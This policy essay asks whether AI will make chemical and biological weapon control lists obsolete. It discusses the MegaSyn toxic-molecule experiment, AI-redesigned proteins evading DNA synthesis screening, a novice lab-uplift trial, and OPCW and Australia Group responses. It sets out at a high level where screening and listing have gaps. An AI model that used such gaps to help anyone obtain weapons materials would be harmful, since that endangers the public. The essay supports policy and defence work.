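People who expect AI to make control lists obsolete usually argue that it can propose harmful chemicals and proteins that no list names, give beginners laboratory skills that used to be scarce, and speed up discovery so much that a new weapon is ready before governments can list it. There is good evidence that AI can propose such chemicals and proteins. The evidence that it helps beginners produce them is much weaker, and governments were slow to list new threats long before AI.

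### Designs that no list names

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, designs drugs with AI software called MegaSyn, which normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how the company's researchers instead had the software look for toxic molecules similar to a known nerve agent and left it running overnight. It produced about 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

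Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. A usable weapon must also be possible to manufacture and stable enough to store. The known weapons in the output suggest that the software was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but they do not show how many of the new ones would work. A laboratory that made and tested one a day would need about 110 years to test them all, though it would presumably start with the most promising.

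The result is still awkward for any list that names each item individually. The Australia Group has listed 91 precursors in four decades, and it could never consider 40,000 candidates one at a time. The general purpose criterion, however, would cover any of these molecules that someone made to poison people.

Proteins raise a similar problem, but private companies do most of the checking. A researcher who has designed a protein on a computer usually orders DNA that encodes it and uses living cells to make it. Many DNA suppliers compare each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. They flag close matches for review and check whether the customer is a genuine institution with a plausible purpose, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes. This is much like export licensing, which also combines a list of dangerous items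 with a check on the buyer.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, tested whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein from this screening. They used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins while trying to preserve their function. They produced roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening programs flagged nearly all the original proteins, but some could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the published paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

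The developers of the screening programs then repaired them during the project, after which the programs detected, on average, 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The team used a computer to predict which designs were likely to work and did not make the proteins to check. Some programs may also have performed well below the average. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by the same group, put four repaired programs through a harder test. Two did well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades, but the group still concluded that screening urgently needs other methods.

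The test shows that AI can get a disguised version of a listed item past a list, and that the list's maintainers can respond by updating software, without waiting for 42 governments to agree. A protein that resembles nothing in the database would be harder to deal with. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an outside expert called predicting future dangerous proteins a significant challenge, because existing software screens for known ones.

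### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

A chemical or protein design is of little use to someone who cannot make it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

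Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow cells, assemble the DNA and produce the virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that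 it was useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

The low success rates make this weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where values below 1 mean that AI made success less likely.

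The trial therefore gives no support to the claim that mid-2025 models turned beginners into virologists, but it does not rule out that the models gave useful help, or show what later models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the tasks that went badly in the trial. A trained biologist might also gain more than a beginner, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

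The organisers also provided the laboratory and all the materials, so participants skipped the stage at which export controls and supplier checks operate, when someone has to obtain equipment and ingredients without attracting attention. Even so, more than nine in ten participants failed. The need for skill was not a complete barrier, though, since five people without AI succeeded within eight weeks.

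Officials sometimes describe the change in stronger terms. At a conference in London in October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an American defence official, said that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapons. The Ministry of Defence's account of the conference, *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, gives no evidence for her claim, and her statement does not separate the effect of AI from that of the other technologies.

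### Six hours against 600 days

The argument that AI will outrun the lists rests on a comparison like this one.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI software proposes 40,000 candidate molecules | Less than 6 hours |
| The Australia Group adopts new entries after a meeting (2020) | About 3 weeks |
| The United States puts Australia Group decisions into law | 4 to 19 months |
| A Wassenaar proposal reaches national law | At least a year |
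| The Convention's first Novichok entries go from proposal to force | 600 days |

The contrast is striking, but it sets the time needed for an idea against the time needed for a law. A weapon-maker also has to manufacture the chemical, test it and produce enough of it. Let D be the time the design takes and M the time for everything after it. Governments need some time, N, to learn about the work and propose an entry, and then a further time, L, to bring the entry into force. The entry arrives before the weapon only if

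N + L < D + M

Suppose M is two years, the upper end of a former Iraqi specialist's estimate of how long his country would have needed to make nerve agents in 2003. With L at 600 days, a one-year design phase would leave governments 495 days to notice the programme and make a proposal. If AI cut the design phase to almost nothing, they would have 130 days.

So faster design can matter a lot if governments find out early. They often don't, or they find out and do nothing, as with the Novichoks before the Salisbury attack. When it takes an attack to start the listing process, the entry is late no matter how long the design took. Someone who wants only enough poison to kill one person may also need much less time to make it, and then a 600-day procedure would be too slow even if the design had taken a year.

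A faster procedure would help somewhat, but someone would still have to identify each item before it could be listed. There are two main ways to write an entry that avoids this delay by covering dangerous items before anyone has designed them.

### Families and functions

If an AI system proposes a new molecule that fits a family entry, like those for the Novichoks, the molecule is already on the list. Software can help identify such molecules, because computers are good at checking a structure against a written pattern.

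A family entry covers only chemicals structurally related to one already known. Thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of scientists. Governments could draw the families more widely, though this would hinder some trade in chemicals with civilian uses. Wider families would still not cover a poisonous molecule with an entirely different structure.

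The other approach is to control an item by its function, whatever its name or structure. The Convention already defines toxic chemicals this way, but a licensing rule based on toxicity would be harder to run. Exporters would have to know how toxic every product is, including products that nobody has tested. They could use software to predict toxicity, but two programs may give different answers, and a company needs to know before it ships whether it is breaking the law.

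The case for control by function is stronger for DNA orders, because screening already depends on software. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that suppliers now judge whether a sequence is of concern mainly by the organism it comes from. As a result, they flag harmless genes from dangerous organisms and can miss a hazardous sequence that resembles nothing on record. A program that could predict what a sequence does would in principle make both mistakes less often.

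Such a program would need to be very accurate. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that one program flagged 4.5 times as many sequences in the study's data set when it checked for other sequences with threatening functions as well as the organisms on the American control list. Some of the extra flags may be well worth having, but someone has to review each of them.

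Even a good program produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 10 orders in 100,000 are dangerous, and a program catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. It will catch nine or ten dangerous orders and flag about 3,000 harmless ones. If reviewers learn that more than 99 per cent of flags are false alarms, they may start to approve flagged orders without much thought.

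Experts also have to agree on which functions are dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent screening developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered of concern. All the programs detected more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Most of the disagreements involved a single program and came from differences in method or in the definition of a sequence of concern. The test covered only a basic set, chosen to match existing recommendations, so agreement would probably be lower on new proteins.

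The Australia Group took a small step in this direction in 2023, when it narrowed its botulinum entry to the types that attack the nervous system. The change made a named entry depend partly on function, which worked because scientists already understood the toxins. If a protein exists only as a computer file, its function is a guess until someone makes it, and governments may have to decide whether to allow that before they know what the protein does.

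### Machines that make DNA and proteins

Governments can also list the machines that turn designs into physical material, instead of the designs themselves. The Australia Group lists DNA and RNA synthesisers according to the length they can make in one piece, and it recently cut the threshold from 1,500 bases to 500. Three bases encode one amino acid, so 500 bases can encode a protein of about 166 amino acids and 1,500 can encode one of 500. The lower threshold therefore adds machines that can make only the shorter genes in one piece.

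Peptide synthesisers, which the group agreed to control in 2024, need a separate entry because they join amino acids directly, without using DNA.

Entries like these have an important advantage over lists of organisms and toxins because a customs officer can apply them without knowing what a customer will make. The entry applies whether the sequence comes from nature or from an AI system. The machines are also physical goods with a manufacturer and a specification, so they are more like reaction vessels than software.

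However, they have the usual weaknesses of equipment controls. Export licences don't cover domestic buyers or machines that laboratories already own. The length threshold will need further changes as the technology improves, as the limits for computers did. Members cut it by two-thirds in one revision, which suggests that the old figure had quickly come to look too generous. Each reduction also extends the controls to more machines that ordinary biologists want to buy.

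A laboratory with its own synthesiser can make DNA without ordering from a supplier, so no supplier checks what it makes. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, told AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that equipment makers could check their customers much as the suppliers do. He cited a 2023 American executive order that encouraged this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

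### Screening orders by law

DNA screening began as a voluntary effort. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have committed to checking both the sequence and the customer. Other companies can skip both checks unless the law where they operate requires them. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that adoption remains limited and that cost is a major reason. One estimate put the customer check at £0.95 per order for longer pieces of DNA. Even at that price, a company that skips the check can undercut one that pays for it.

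Britain, the United States, the European Union and New Zealand have all put forward guidance or legislation to make screening more systematic, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. British guidance published in October 2024 was voluntary. An American framework from the same year expected federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

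A rule tied to public funding covers most university laboratories but not privately funded buyers. A binding rule covers every supplier in the country, but a customer may still be able to order from a country without one. DNA screening has no equivalent of the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, so a supplier that refuses an order may not know whether the customer then placed it with another company.

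Order screening's main strength is that it combines a list with a judgement about the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but a supplier using only a list would have to refuse everyone or supply everyone. The customer check could also catch a suspicious buyer whose order matches nothing in the database, but not if the supplier checks customers only after sequence screening flags their orders.

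### AI on the inspectors' side

Customer checks are slow because someone has to find out whether an institution exists, what it works on and whether the person placing the order belongs there. AI can do some of that searching, and researchers have begun to test it for DNA orders. It could also help a licensing officer look into an unfamiliar trading company. It would help less with a front company that has a convincing website and plausible documents, because the AI would be relying on the same false information as the officer.

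A more immediate use of AI for the OPCW is processing the declarations that governments send it in several languages. The OPCW working group recommends a system that would translate them, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database. Software could then look for inconsistencies, such as figures for a site that do not match those from earlier years. A human expert would review and approve each record.

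This could make better use of information the OPCW already has, but it could not recover details that governments never supply, such as the exact output of a Schedule 3 plant or the existence of a secret factory.

The working group also suggests using AI to search for threats before an enemy finds them. Software could map the chemicals that resemble known warfare agents, predict which are dangerous, and look for ways to make them from unscheduled precursors. The OPCW would then know where the schedules have gaps and could prepare its laboratories to recognise new agents.

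This is the most direct answer to the results of Urbina's team, since it uses the same kind of search for defence. It would also produce a catalogue of possible weapons, which would have to be guarded closely by the OPCW. If the OPCW proposed a new schedule entry based on this work, all 193 members would see the proposal, and publication would reveal to everyone else which chemicals had caused concern. An entry for a family of chemicals would reveal somewhat less than one for a named chemical, because it would not show which chemical in the family was the most dangerous. The members would also have to decide whether a computer's prediction is enough to justify an entry, whereas in the Novichok case they had laboratory results from an actual attack.

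### What the OPCW and the Australia Group have done

The OPCW set up its working group on AI for 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries. The group's report of March 2026 makes 16 recommendations. Besides the uses of AI already mentioned, it recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer software for planning how to make a chemical, with special attention to products that don't check users' identities. It also recommends that the OPCW draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could share.

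The group's 16 recommendations include no change to the schedules or to the procedure for amending them, which may reflect its remit. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) explains that the group looked at AI from a purely scientific and technical point of view and left political questions to the Director-General and the member states. The group also acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The OPCW can ask software companies to check their users but cannot make them do it.

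In September 2026 China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on using AI to manage chemical safety and security. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that nearly 50 participants from 31 countries attended for lectures, site visits and exercises. At the opening, a Chinese vice-minister offered to help develop shared AI tools for implementing the Convention and to help developing countries catch up in digital skills. The report dates from the second day and covers the workshop's aims, not its results. The offer is notable because China is a leading critic of the Australia Group, whose technical discussions are open only to participants, while shared tools for the Convention would be open to all its members.

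The Australia Group has a standing body of technical experts on new technologies. At the 2024 plenary, participants discussed AI, DNA synthesis and automation (Australia Group, 2024). They also revised the published factors for deciding what to list, so that the lists could adapt to new agents, precursors and equipment. In June 2026 they discussed AI again and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement. They also discussed new ways of producing chemicals and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology.

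The statement announces no controls aimed specifically at AI. That may be sensible, because the group's practical strength is in controlling materials and machines, and it has tightened those entries. Brockmann points out that delays can occur because governments do not yet agree on how dangerous a new technology is, not only because procedures fail. He thinks the group should be more open about the limits of list-based controls and put more emphasis on rules that do not depend on a list, especially for transfers of know-how.

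### Are named lists becoming obsolete?

People who think lists will stay useful point out that a digital design has to become a physical object before it can hurt anyone. Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" for this reason. In chemistry, software can suggest a route, choose reagents and improve reaction conditions, but somebody still has to obtain the precursors and equipment. The OPCW working group notes that the need for these, and for the practical knowledge chemists gain by solving problems at the bench, has historically held back illicit production. Aum Shinrikyo's poor-quality sarin fits this account.

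The opposing view is that lists of named agents cover a shrinking share of the danger. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that current screening rules are still built around known pathogens, although someone could in theory cause harm with synthetic DNA that doesn't copy a sequence from any of them. On this view, adding names to the lists helps only against people who copy known agents.

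Both arguments can be right, because they concern different lists. A list of agents goes out of date when someone invents a new agent, but a list of precursors or machines does so only when someone finds a way to do without the listed items, which is usually harder. AI may help with this too, and the OPCW working group takes seriously the possibility that software could find routes through unlisted precursors. But a proposed route is only a prediction until someone tests it in a laboratory, and a government that learns of it can list the new precursor.

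Most attackers have also had little need for new agents. Syria used chlorine, which armies had used in 1915, and Aum made a decades-old nerve agent. A new agent mainly helps someone who wants to avoid controls or make the poison hard to identify, as a state might when planning an assassination. Such a state has its own laboratories and chemists, so export controls are unlikely to stop it.

Automation could weaken the argument from physical inputs. Some companies now run cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. Others are developing "self-driving" laboratories, in which software also chooses the next experiment. Customers of these laboratories may never buy a reaction vessel or handle a precursor, so the OPCW working group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would give only a partial picture. It finds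 that self-driving systems are still used mostly in advanced research.

Cloud laboratories may be easier to supervise than this suggests. The working group cites a RAND study that identified only 15 organisations running them, and each can record its customers and what they ask the robots to do. A government could require operators to check both, as some DNA suppliers already do. Operators would still need a list of dangerous chemicals and sequences to compare with the requests, and would also have to judge the purpose of any unfamiliar experiment.
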